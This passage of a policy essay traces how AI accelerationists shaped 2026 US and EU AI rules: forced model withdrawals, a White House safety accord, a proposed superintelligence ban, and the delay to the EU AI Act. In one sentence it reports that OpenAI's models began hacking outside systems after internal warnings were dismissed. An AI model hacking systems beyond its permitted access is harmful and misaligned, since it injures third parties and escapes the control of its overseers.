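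This is probably the best-documented case of accelerationist influence on a federal decision. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was an eternity in AI and that China would catch up. They had access to the president, who cut the period by two thirds. But they didn't get rid of the order, which the law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) called a notable departure for an administration that had revoked Biden's order. The security agencies gained a new right of first look, though with less time than the draft allowed.

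The voluntary approach became partly compulsory ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the June order expressly denies creating a licence.

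Biden had only required companies to report what they were doing. Trump, whom Andreessen had helped to elect, had now taken two models off the market without a new law or a public rule, an action that nothing in accelerationist doctrine would recommend.

One possible explanation is that the government had a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Rivals could also have gained from its absence. But the request to OpenAI, whose president was one of the movement's largest donors, suggests that security officials feared what the models could do. Those officials also wanted the technology for themselves. In May the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight AI companies for work on its classified networks, according to the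 White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

Nobody outside could check how the system worked. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework made under the June order, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which favours AI regulation. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release it. Accelerationists who distrust official discretion ought to have joined the complaint, since a company can't plan around rules it hasn't seen.

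### The accord on "Super Intelligence"

Trump's rhetoric remained accelerationist. In mid-September he called the dangers of AI a "hoax" and described himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He was reacting to warnings from researchers, including Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic. The hosts of *All-In* told listeners that the alarm was an organised campaign by "doomers".

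Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI, because Trump prefers that term. In the one-page text, the companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it.

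*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation. Sacks treated it as settling the matter and said the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei, who also signed it, called it only "a start". The accord's mention of future "laws or regulations" is vague enough to support both readings. Basu links the timing to a series of safety failures. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

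Self-regulation is close to what the accelerationists had asked for, but the president now set deadlines for it. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Most of the companies already had safety staff, so the auditors matter more. SB 1047, the bill that Andreessen Horowitz had fought in 2024, would also have required auditors, though with a state attorney general to enforce it.

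### Bannon, Sanders and the proposed ban

The populist right had distrusted the technology investors from the start. When Trump appointed Krishnan in December 2024, activists attacked his support for skilled immigration, and Bannon took their side against Musk. Bannon then helped defeat the moratorium. Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, argues from a conservative position that Big Tech runs Trump's coalition and has deceived social conservatives.

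On 15 September 2026 Bannon appeared on the same stage as Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, at a Washington event organised by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for control of AI. Both attacked the power of AI billionaires, but they disagreed about almost everything else. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology completely (Curi 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Bannon also wanted Trump to issue an order because he thought legislation would take too long (Shepard and Birnbaum 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*).

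Later that month Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw both AI that surpasses people and AI with certain warning traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a new AI department. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that existing models already have these traits. The bill has not become law, and the president, who calls the danger a hoax, would surely veto it. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that improves itself, his priority for the next Congress.

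Opponents of acceleration have so far been much better at blocking measures than at passing them. They defeated the moratorium because they didn't have to agree on an alternative. To write a law, Bannon and Sanders would have to agree on what to do about China and who should hold power over the companies. Casar's narrower ban would threaten accelerationists most, because Land and Verdon based their hopes on AI improving itself.

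### Europe's delay

The European Union has few accelerationists, but it also postponed AI rules. Companies were supposed to comply from August 2026 with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

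Europe had ordinary reasons for this. The technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, and several governments hadn't yet named the authorities to enforce the rules. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned that overlapping regulation was holding back European technology. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The American government was also complaining about European technology rules, which may have added to the pressure.

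The entrepreneur Andreas Klinger started a small movement called eu/acc in 2024, taking the name from e/acc. Its supporters mostly wanted a single legal form for start-ups across the European Union, which had little to do with the AI Act. The delay to the Act would almost certainly have happened without them.

Some of the loosening of American AI rules would probably have happened without accelerationists, since American companies wanted lighter rules at least as much and had more influence. The G20 countries, including China and Russia, have also endorsed non-binding principles for light regulation of AI, and their endorsement is not generally attributed to accelerationist manifestos.

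But the Europeans still intend to enforce the duties they postponed, and they kept their rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Trump, by contrast, abolished the only federal reporting rules and then tried to stop the states from enforcing their own. He had promised to abolish the federal rules before Andreessen endorsed him. Accelerationists supplied advisers, arguments and probably some of the drafting for the effort against state rules, but most of what they wanted still depends on Congress, where the Senate has rejected it once by 99 votes to 1.
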